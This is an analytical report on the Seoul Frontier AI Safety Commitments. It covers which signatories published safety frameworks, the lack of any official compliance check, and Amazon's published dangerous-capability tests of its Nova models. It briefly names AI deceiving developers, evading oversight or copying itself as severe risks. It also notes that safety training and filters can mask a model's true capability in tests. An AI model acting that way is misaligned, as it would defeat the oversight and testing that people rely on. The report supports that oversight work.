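# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the spread of dangerous-capability testing

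## What the Seoul commitments asked for, and who signed

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge that sixteen AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting on AI safety hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy that sets out how the company will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Four more companies have since joined, bringing the total to twenty.

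Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. All three had close ties to AI safety researchers, who came up with the idea of a framework. Samsung, IBM and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had not published one. The main question about the Seoul commitments is whether a voluntary pledge could get companies like these to adopt the practice.

### Tests, thresholds and frameworks

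A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could seriously help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, or cause it by itself. Testers may give the model questions written by biologists and compare its answers with those of experts. They may also watch novices work with the model to measure uplift, which is how much it adds to what a person could do with other tools. A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to bring out the most the model can do, which researchers call elicitation.

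A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company says stronger safeguards, or a halt, become necessary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025), by the testing non-profit METR, collects the companies' wordings. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon and use it. OpenAI has a similar threshold for novices but measures the help against the tools available in 2021, so a model's help still counts even if chatbots released since then already offered it.

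An if-then rule combines a test with a threshold. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives a worked example for biological weapons. The developer tests whether its model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work. If it could, the developer must ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get that help from the model, and that nobody can steal the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who had them could run it without restrictions. If the developer cannot keep users from getting that help, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it protects the weights as well as it can and builds no more models with that ability until its security improves.

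A full framework combines rules like this with procedures. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides a typical framework into four parts: identifying risks, assessing models for them, mitigating them, and governing the company so that it follows its own policy.

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal on 26 September 2023, after Anthropic had published the first such policy on 19 September. But METR had already been advising several parties, and Anthropic's chief executive credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, which ARC Evals was part of (Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

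METR described these policies as a first step that "safety-concerned labs could take themselves", but expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The two governments extended the idea to many more companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the Seoul pledge to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. The Seoul text has counterparts to all five elements METR wanted a policy to cover: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability.

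### The eight commitments

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in the AGORA policy database, has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes".

In Paragraph I, companies commit to assessing the risks of their frontier models throughout a model's life. They promise to do this before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". The assessments should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider, as appropriate, results from outside evaluators, including the companies' home governments.

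Paragraph II, the centre of the pledge, commits each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduce it, to check whether a model has crossed them, and to monitor how close it is to doing so. Companies should take input from trusted actors when they set the thresholds, and respect the international agreements their home governments have joined. They should also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

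Under paragraph III, companies explain how they will choose and apply mitigations, such as changes to a model's behaviour or tighter security for unreleased weights. Under paragraph IV, they set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and they continue to develop or deploy it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This wording could require a company to stop work on a model that it never meant to sell.

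In Paragraph V, companies promise to keep investing in the work set out in the earlier paragraphs as the science improves. In Paragraph VI, on accountability, they promise to follow the first five commitments, assign roles and responsibilities, and provide enough resources.

The last two paragraphs cover transparency and outside participation. Under paragraph VII, companies agree to be publicly transparent about how they implement paragraphs I to VI, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, as appropriate. Under paragraph VIII, they agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks and the framework, so a company that involves none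 of them can comply by saying so.

In the text before the numbered paragraphs, the companies affirm a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and publicly reporting what models can and cannot do. They also reserve the right to change their approach, provided that they announce the change and give reasons.

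### What each company decides for itself

Each company sets its own thresholds. Governments may contribute, as appropriate, but nobody has to approve the result. Alaga and colleagues point out that no universal standard for acceptable risk exists, so each developer picks its own. Six months after the summit, the question of who should set thresholds was still open. *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), a call for papers from the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), listed who should set them, and why, among the topics for discussion.

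The companies' text does not define "severe" either. A day after the pledge, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union gave some examples in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). A model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also planned to develop proposals for thresholds before the Paris summit. But the companies did not sign the ministers' statement, and neither did China, which was home to one of the pledge's signatories at the time and is now home to three. Researchers who want a numerical threshold have had to set their own. Alaga and colleagues set theirs for catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage,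 and concede that this is somewhat arbitrary.

Companies can also choose the form of their thresholds, basing them on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. The only firm requirement is that someone should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The pledge applies only to "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. As long as a company's best model trails the leaders, the company can argue that none of its models are covered yet. This problem was known, since UK AISI asked in its call what help companies would need if they had yet to produce a frontier system.

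All this weakens the promise not to deploy. The promise binds a company only once the company decides that its model is a frontier model, that the model has reached a threshold the company itself chose, and that no safeguard is good enough. A company acting in good faith may well stop at that point, but one that would rather not stop can dispute any of these judgments with its critics, and the text names no one to settle the disagreement.

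The commitments explicitly commit companies to publishing a framework by a deadline, but are less clear about whether companies must publish test results. The best argument that they must comes from paragraph VII, which promises public transparency about how companies carry out paragraph I. Since paragraph I is about assessing models, companies would owe the public some account of the assessments. The promise to report capabilities and limitations also supports this reading. But neither passage mentions a test report, sets a date or specifies how much detail is enough, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report on the pledge, identified the exception for commercial information as a limit on the whole transparency promise. A company could publish a framework, keep every result private and still make a reasonable case that it had complied.

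Some people who welcomed the pledge said it was a beginning. In the UK government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany the pledge.

### The signatories

The table groups the companies by the country of their headquarters, which is how the pledge defines a "home government".

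| Home country | Signed 21 May 2024 | Added 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

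The February date is the day Britain changed the official list. The log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows a single update since publication, and MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported the four new names that day, a Friday. The Paris summit opened on the Monday, so NVIDIA, 01.AI and MiniMax had three days between their public pledge and the deadline. Magic, a Californian start-up that works on automating code and research, had already published its framework in July 2024, about seven months before its name appeared on the list.

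Companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments may still have made safety commitments elsewhere. DeepSeek, the best-known non-signatory, joined sixteen other Chinese companies in December 2024 in a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strongly similar to the international efforts.

### Which signatories had few ties to the safety field

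Nobody keeps a register of closeness to the AI safety field. An outsider can look for four signs at the time a company signed:

- People: leaders or senior advisers who come from AI safety research or have publicly endorsed its central worries.
- Money: funders known for backing safety work, or a large stake in a company that has such ties.
- Test partners: outside specialists, such as METR or the British institute, who examine the company's models for dangerous capabilities.
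- Earlier policies: a published framework, or a founding role in an industry body devoted to frontier risks.

A signatory with none of these signs, or only a faint trace of one, had few ties to the field. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly had more. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the chief executives of all three endorsed the May 2023 statement that called the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority, and that the three companies (Google, in DeepMind's case) helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. They also had the only frameworks among the sixteen signatories.

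A company can agree to testing long before any testing happens, so an agreement with a test partner is limited evidence that its models have been tested. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four large developers agreed to open their models to the British institute before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

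Several companies are borderline. Elon Musk's xAI had no framework in May 2024, but its safety adviser Dan Hendrycks, who spoke for it in the British press release, directs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement. Musk had also signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Microsoft was a founder of the Frontier Model Forum and a major investor in OpenAI, yet had no framework. Amazon's link was mainly financial, through its stake in Anthropic. Such a stake gives a company a close view of how another one works but does not put safety researchers on its own staff, so Amazon is nearer to the weakly tied group than Microsoft is. Magic is hard to place for a different reason, since it already had a framework when it joined and did not need the pledge to produce one.

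Meta, Naver, Samsung, G42, Cohere, IBM and NVIDIA fit the description better. None had a framework when it signed, and none was a founding member of the Forum. Some of their statements in the UK government release also suggest different priorities. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was encouraged that attention had moved to "the most pressing concerns", in which he included misinformation, data security and bias. Nick Clegg of Meta wrote mostly about the merits of releasing models openly. Press statements are weak evidence, though, and a company can consult safety researchers without disclosing it, so these placements are judgements based on what was visible.

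### Documents, testing plans and reported tests

When people say that dangerous-capability testing has spread to a company, they may mean that the company published a document, adopted a testing plan, or ran tests and reported them. A company that has taken one of these steps has not necessarily taken the next.

The document is a published framework that identifies severe risks and describes how the company will handle them. Writing one can take serious work. Amodei said that Anthropic's first policy took 10 to 20 per cent of his time and half of a co-founder's for three months. But a company can meet the Seoul deadline with a much less thorough one.

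A testing plan is more specific, setting out which capabilities the company will test for, when it will test, how hard the testers will try to elicit them, and what result would trigger stronger safeguards. Many documents contain only part of such a plan. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine had capability thresholds, nine covered the timing of evaluations, and seven included a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities.

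A test counts as reported only if the company names the model, describes what the testers did and publishes the result in enough detail for an outsider to compare it with the threshold. A statement that only says a model passed its safety evaluations is not enough. Some companies may run careful tests without publishing the results, and their models may be safer for it, but outsiders cannot tell these companies apart from those that ran no tests.

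## The February 2025 deadline: who published, who did not, and what followed

When the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, about eleven of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework, though one framework was a draft. A twelfth company had published one by March, and no later count is higher than twelve.

The best record of who published is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that links to the frameworks signatories have published. An early version lists eleven frameworks, including one from xAI labelled a draft, and lists NVIDIA among the companies that had published nothing. By March 2025, when METR released a new edition of its comparison of frameworks, NVIDIA had also published, bringing the total to twelve. Eleven is therefore the better figure for the deadline, but it may be one too high, because the xAI draft that METR linked to in March has 20 February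 in its file name, ten days after the summit opened. It is unclear whether xAI had posted an earlier draft in time.

| Signatory | First safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, before the Seoul summit |
| Magic | July 2024, before it joined the pledge |
| Naver | Between May 2024 and February 2025 |
| Meta | February 2025 |
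| G42 | February 2025 |
| Cohere | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 |
| Amazon | February 2025 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft); 20 August 2025 (final) |
| NVIDIA | By March 2025 |
| IBM | None; a summary of its existing AI governance |
| Samsung Electronics | None on METR's count; a framework for on-device AI |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None |
| Mistral AI | None |
| Zhipu AI | None |
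| Inflection AI | None |
| 01.AI | None |
| MiniMax | None |

Some of the February dates are inferred from METR's list, which seems to run in order of publication. It places G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon after Meta, which published shortly before the summit, and before xAI. The file names are consistent with these dates. Cohere's ends in "february-2025", and Amazon's contains "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests that someone was still editing the document the day before the summit.

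### Half of those who started with nothing

Three companies published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so those frameworks do not count towards the pledge's reach. The other nine signatories with a framework are late adopters, which published their first one after the summit. Magic is a late adopter only by date, because it published its framework after the summit but before it joined the pledge.

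Sixteen companies joined the pledge without a framework, thirteen in May 2024 and three in February 2025. Half of them then published one: Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. That share is probably the fairest single measure of how many companies kept their promise.

The figure rises to ten if IBM and Samsung are counted. In its March 2025 report, METR said that both had published similar documents in response to the pledge. But METR leaves them off the list of frameworks on its web page, because IBM only summarised its existing practices, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung wrote about AI that runs on its devices.

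Six companies published in a single month after having nearly nine months to do so, so they were almost certainly writing to the deadline. New publications then stopped, and METR listed the same twelve companies in December 2025 as it had in March. The eight companies that missed the deadline had no second date to meet, and none of them seems to have published since.

The companies that had published frameworks kept revising them, and xAI's changes are the hardest to judge. Its draft described quantitative thresholds, metrics and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. The final version, dated 20 August 2025, describes those that xAI "may utilize", which is hardly firmer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine large developers, found that the August version still had numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks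 and for loss of control. xAI measures the biological and chemical risk that remains after its safeguards, using an in-house set of harmless and restricted questions that it wrote with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. But the index found no procedure linking a breach of a threshold to a decision about deployment. METR's December comparison was more favourable, crediting the final version with conditions for halting deployment that the draft had lacked. However, METR also dropped xAI from the companies that say when and how often they will run evaluations.

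### The Midas tracker

A company can publish a document and still fall short of the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit technology watchdog, found in its report card, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. The ten included Meta and xAI, which had published documents, and Mistral, which had not.

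The tracker also gave each company a letter grade, ranging from a B- for Anthropic to an F for six companies. These grades are one group's opinion of how good the policies are on paper and, where there is any evidence, in practice. The Midas Project found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with specifically addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks, models acting autonomously and models that deceive their developers.

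*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, groups the tracker's results into six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short. The Midas Project's press release does not name the six companies that received an F, but the most likely candidates are the six of the original sixteen that are missing from METR's list of frameworks (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu). If so, an F mostly meant that a company had published nothing METR would count, and the four partial passes went to companies that had published a real but incomplete document.

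So "twelve of twenty" and "six of sixteen" can both be right. METR counts a company once it has published a policy for managing severe risks, while the Midas Project checked for each part of the pledge. The stricter test is more informative but needs more judgement, because the Seoul text leaves so much to the companies. In February 2025, for example, Google DeepMind warned in its framework that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The pledge has no rule for deciding whether this was an honest statement about a problem that no company can solve alone, or whether Google had made optional a process it had promised to two governments.

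### The companies that published nothing

Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi have not published even a substitute like IBM's or Samsung's. The evidence runs to mid-2026 for most of them. The Future of Life Institute, using material gathered up to 3 June 2026, recorded the frameworks of Mistral and Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai) as not published. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, found none from Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI. They counted eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to honour the commitment. These eight are all the signatories missing from METR's list, including Inflection.

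None of the five seems to have given a public reason. What follows is therefore mostly a matter of ruling explanations out.

Mistral has come closest to explaining itself. After it finished last in the 2026 index, it told the news agency AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, so unlike a developer that keeps its models on its own servers, it cannot withdraw a model once people have copied it. But its objection to the index does not excuse Mistral from the pledge, which let every company choose its own thresholds. Meta also released models openly, and it published a framework. The index's reviewers offer another explanation, that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier models and sometimes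 dismiss them.

Mistral signed the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that companies can use to show they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The code commits developers of the most capable models to write a safety and security framework before they put a model on the market. Mistral may therefore have, or be writing, a framework that outsiders have not seen. A private framework would be better than none, but the Seoul commitments asked for a public one.

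Zhipu is the strangest case. In October 2025 its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No one in the leadership of the other eight companies in the index signed it. Zhipu also answered the index's questionnaire, which four of the nine companies did not. So neither indifference to extreme risks nor a general refusal to talk to safety groups explains its missing framework very well.

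A better guess is that Zhipu looks to the Chinese government for its safety policy. The index's reviewers criticise it for "passive deference to regulation". According to Zhang and colleagues, Chinese rules require a company to register a public-facing model that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers subjects such as socialist values, discrimination and users' rights, and the rules as a whole mainly target harmful content and ordinary security failures. A company could therefore meet every requirement without writing down how much help with a biological weapon would be intolerable.

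This may also hold for MiniMax and 01.AI, though there is less evidence. Joining just before the deadline excuses publishing a framework late, but not failing to publish one well over a year later. They also had an example to follow in their own language and legal setting. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a risk management framework for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines", at which a developer adds protections and oversight, and "red lines", at which it may have to restrict further development or release. One of the red lines for biology is making it easier to obtain and spread harmful agents, and the framework lists the benchmarks for testing this.

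The lack of publication extends beyond frameworks to the results of risk evaluations. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published any.

Inflection is the only American company among the five. In the UK government's announcement of May 2024, its co-founder Reid Hoffman called the commitments "such a crucial step forward in managing the most severe risks", but the company then published nothing. Like MiniMax and 01.AI, it could argue that none of its models were frontier models. This is a fair reason for not running expensive tests, but a weaker one for not publishing a few pages on what would happen if the company reached the frontier. Magic published roughly that while it was still a start-up. METR has written an example framework for developers in this position and offers to help companies that want to write their own.

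### Nobody had the job of checking

The Seoul text did not assign anyone to check who had kept the pledge. It mentioned the Paris summit only to set the deadline.

Before the deadline, the UK government tried to help by hosting a conference in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024. It expected developers to set out details of their safety frameworks and discuss with researchers how to put the Seoul commitments into practice. UK AISI put support for companies without a framework on the agenda. Such support is more useful to a company that is willing but behind schedule than to one that has decided not to write a framework.

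After the deadline, neither host government seems to have publicly said which companies had published, or criticised any that had not. No safety institute seems to have been given that task either. If ministers had agreed on shared risk thresholds, as they had planned, an official reviewer would at least have had a standard for judging the companies.

The ITU report shows how complete the gap was. The ITU is a United Nations agency, yet its report cited the Midas Project on whether companies had kept a promise made to two governments.

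The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, did not return to the Seoul deadline, so a company could miss it without having to answer for it at a summit. Companies in New Delhi made new voluntary commitments on data about how people use AI and on evaluating models in more languages. Both are worth having, particularly for countries whose languages developers tend to neglect, but neither requires a company to set a threshold for severe risk or to produce the framework that was due at the Paris summit.

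### Should civil society do the reviewing?

There is a decent case for leaving non-profits to judge whether companies kept the pledge. They are quick; the Midas Project announced its findings nine days after the deadline. They can also be blunter than Britain and South Korea, which had brokered the pledge and had every reason to call it a success. South Korea would have had to judge Naver and Samsung, and either government would have found it awkward to fail a Chinese company in public so soon after persuading it to sign.

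An official inspection might also have put companies off signing. The pledge was meant to reach companies that were new to this work, and some of them presumably signed because it required so little. If signing had meant accepting a government examiner, Naver or G42 might have no framework today. Nobody can test this, but it is a serious argument for keeping the requirements light at the start.

It does not justify doing nothing. A government could have kept a public list of who had published and who had not, without doing any grading. METR keeps such a list on one web page. An official one would have taken an afternoon to make, and the companies that had not published would have found it harder to ignore than METR's.

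The case against relying on outsiders seems stronger than the case for it, mainly because outsiders cannot see enough. To learn whether a company gave its home government the details it kept from the public, a non-profit has to ask, and the company can decline to answer. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba all ignored the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, Mistral after what the institute's president, Max Tegmark, described as many attempts to reach it. Even a reply is limited evidence, because it is the company's own account. The index records most of Anthropic's framework as fully implemented and operational based on Anthropic's own answer.

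Coverage is also patchy. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, only seven of which signed at Seoul. The Midas Project graded the original sixteen. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the twelve developers that had published something. None of the three covers MiniMax or 01.AI, which joined late and published nothing. A company that publishes a weak framework can expect detailed criticism from several groups, while a small company that publishes nothing may get no grade at all. If bad publicity is the only penalty, this gives small companies a reason not to publish.

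*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concludes that the commitments in companies' frameworks are often too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company has kept them. A regulator with the right powers can ask the company what a sentence means, but a non-profit can only mark the document down, and the company can then say that the non-profit used the wrong criteria, as Mistral did. METR, whose list of frameworks almost everyone relies on, says on the page that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance. It also advises companies on writing these policies, which would make it an odd choice of auditor.

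Companies keep rewriting their frameworks, so a single check in February 2025 would not have been enough. METR's record for Anthropic shows seven new versions since the deadline. The February 2026 version dropped the company's commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, and Anthropic cited the difficulty of acting alone. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

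The Seoul commitments let companies revise their frameworks. It is hard to say whether a framework that makes a pause depend on competitors still honours the promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model. With no reviewer to decide, each company currently decides for itself.

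## Amazon: from a pledge to published test results

Amazon signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, published its framework in February 2025, and reported its first tests under that framework in July 2025. Its record shows how a voluntary pledge can lead to a test report and how useful such a report is.

### What Amazon did before Seoul

Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the British government asked developers for their policies for managing increasingly capable models, including the conditions under which they would consider further deployment unsafe. Amazon named no such conditions in its reply, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It wrote that measuring what frontier models can do was "an evolving science", and that researchers still had to agree on what a capability is and how it relates to risk.

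Amazon was already testing its models, though. It used threat modelling and red-teaming to judge whether its Titan language models made harm more likely or more severe than internet access alone would, and concluded that they did not. This is close to a test for uplift. Amazon tested during development, before release and afterwards, and hired outside red-teamers where its own staff lacked the expertise. But it gave the government its conclusion without scores, and did not say what result would have led it to a different one.

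### Three thresholds

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework fills that gap. On its first page Amazon links to the Seoul text, which it calls the "Korea Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and thanks METR for feedback. It then sets one threshold for each of three risks:

- CBRN weapons: the model gives expert-level, interactive instruction whose "material uplift" would let someone without specialist knowledge "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon.
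- Offensive cyber operations: the model gives enough uplift for a moderately skilled actor, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, to "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automate their exploitation.
- Automated AI research: the model can take the place of human researchers at every stage of building and releasing frontier models that pose severe risks, for example by speeding up work on CBRN weapons.

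These thresholds are high. A model that took a novice most of the way to a weapon would not meet the first, and one that did nearly all of an AI lab's research under human direction would not meet the third. Amazon does not quantify "material" or "reliably". It also counts only the uplift beyond what other public research and tools provide, without a fixed baseline like OpenAI's, so the threshold could keep rising as rival chatbots improve.

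Amazon promises two kinds of test. A "maximal capability evaluation" measures the most the model can do, and a "safeguards evaluation" then checks whether the protections are good enough. The methods are automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which Amazon describes as controlled trials comparing people with and without the model. Amazon says it will test during training, before deploying a new frontier model, and before any major update that could meaningfully raise a deployed model's abilities.

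If a model crosses a threshold, the testers report this to the senior vice-president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Amazon then strengthens its safeguards and security and tests the model again, and senior leaders decide whether to go ahead. If the safeguards still cannot contain the risk, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has better ones. It also promises to publish information about the evaluation with each launch.

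All of this governs deployment. METR finds no condition in the framework for halting development, although signatories of the Seoul commitments promise not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they cannot contain. Amazon could therefore keep training a model that had crossed a threshold, and use it internally, as long as it tightened security. The omission is most serious for the third threshold, because a model that automates AI research would do that work inside the company, before any public release.

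### The tests of Nova Premier

In July 2025, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues at Amazon reported their tests of Nova Premier, then the company's most capable model, in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. They found the model below all three thresholds and safe to release.

The most revealing test was on biology. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, put 120 questions to the model, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and the delivery of agents. Three experts scored each answer blind. The model refused 17 per cent of the questions, partly deflected another 18 per cent and answered the remaining 78 questions directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as questions it should definitely not answer. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability necessary, but not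 sufficient, for crossing the threshold on biological threats.

Amazon deserves some credit for publishing that. But nobody compared people with and without the model, so this was not an uplift study in the framework's sense. The experts' questions also left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the same threshold covers.

Nova Premier showed more knowledge of cyber operations than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but did no better on forty "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must break a program, website or cipher to recover a hidden string. Amazon's security staff also tried to get the model to write malware that evades detection and to find flaws in old versions of open-source software. They judged that the model met the framework's safety requirements, partly because it deflected requests or content filters intervened.

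That reasoning is weak. In one exercise, the filters blocked the model just before it could write a working attack. Krishna and colleagues suggest that its unfinished answers to the cryptographic puzzles probably reflected safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If so, the model could do more than its score shows, and the test measured the safeguards at least as much as the ability. Amazon says in *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its answers to an OECD reporting scheme, that it uses maximal capability assessments, but a test with the filters running is not one.

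To test automated AI research, the team used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks built by METR. One task was to repair a language model with a deliberately corrupted component. Nova Premier worked out much of the hidden design from error messages, but the model it submitted crashed. The team also ran a hundred simulations in which several copies of Nova Premier worked together or competed. Other AI models acting as judges flagged behaviour for review in 56 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 33 per cent for Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged behaviour and decided that none of it crossed a threshold.

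METR read the transcripts for six RE-Bench tasks and rescored the submissions. It found every solution either broken or well below the reference, saw no sign that refusals were hiding ability, and agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold. It also noticed that filters had been active in the simulations, and advised Amazon to repeat some of the tests with the filters off.

In summary, Krishna and colleagues write that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release, but the reviews they describe were narrower. Nemesys looked at biology and METR at AI research, and no outsider seems to have reviewed the cyber tests.

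### Wider tests for Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon tested its next generation of models more thoroughly. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study by Nemesys with nearly 800 participants, covering all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Nemesys judged the model to be below the overall threshold, but found meaningful uplift in the radiological part, where the model improved the scientific and technical side of participants' attack plans. Amazon responded by adding filters and monitoring for those topics.

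This is the clearest case of a test changing one of Amazon's products. The framework did not require the change, because the model had not crossed the threshold. The report omits the effect size, the tasks, the participants' backgrounds, and whether the new filters were in place when the model was released. "Meaningful" could therefore refer to anything from a slight improvement to one that should have delayed the release.

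The benchmark scores are more specific. The table gives the 2026 report's figures, as percentages.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Answers multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP-Chem | Answers the same kind of questions on chemistry | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA | Corrects an error planted in a laboratory procedure | 34 | 48 | 49 |
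| BioLP-Bench | Gives long answers about laboratory protocols | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshoots difficult virology experiments | 15 | 30 | 29 |

On the test in the last row, both newer models scored above expert virologists, who average 22.1 per cent even with internet access. Krishna and colleagues mention the experts' average but do not comment on the comparison. A written test cannot show that a novice could do the laboratory work, and the threshold requires much more than troubleshooting. But Amazon's own definition includes "expert-level" instruction, so they should have explained why a score above the experts' was not a warning sign.

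The cyber tests became more realistic too. Amazon connected the model to Hack The Box, a training platform with simulated company networks, and let it work alone, then with extra context where it had failed, then alongside a person. Amazon found only marginal gains, in cloud security. At one point the report defines the cyber threshold as enabling a "non-expert", rather than the moderately skilled actor in the framework. A non-expert needs more help from a model, so this wording would make the threshold harder to cross, although the final finding uses the original definition.

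Other parts stayed the same or covered less. The report has no results from multi-agent simulations and no information on whether Amazon followed METR's advice to switch off the filters. METR again agreed that the model was below the AI research threshold, this time in a statement of its own. It said it had relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon shared, along with information to help rule out severe under-elicitation. METR was therefore checking Amazon's interpretation of evidence that Amazon had mostly chosen and produced itself.

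Self-reported results are limited because Amazon picks the tests, decides how much effort to put into them, and can leave out results. Both reports include unflattering findings, which is some reassurance that Amazon did not publish only favorable results. But outsiders cannot repeat the 800-person study or find out which tests Amazon ran but did not report.

*Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amazon's AI chief, Peter DeSantis, conceded in June 2026 that the company's models "haven't been at the frontier". Models that trail the leaders would probably fall below such high thresholds whether the testing was careful or careless. So although the results are good evidence that Amazon ran tests, they are weak evidence that its framework would stop a dangerous model.

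### Would Amazon have tested anyway?

The framework appears to have prompted the tests. The first report came five months after the framework, covers its three thresholds in order, and declares Nova Premier safe under the commitments Amazon made at the Paris summit. The second describes the framework as requiring an assessment before every release.

But a company with a safety policy will naturally present its tests as part of that policy, even tests it had planned long before. In 2023, Amazon was already using outside red-teamers to compare its models with an internet baseline. Most of the benchmarks are public. Amazon also runs much of the world's cloud computing, so it has its own reasons to find out whether its model can write malware.

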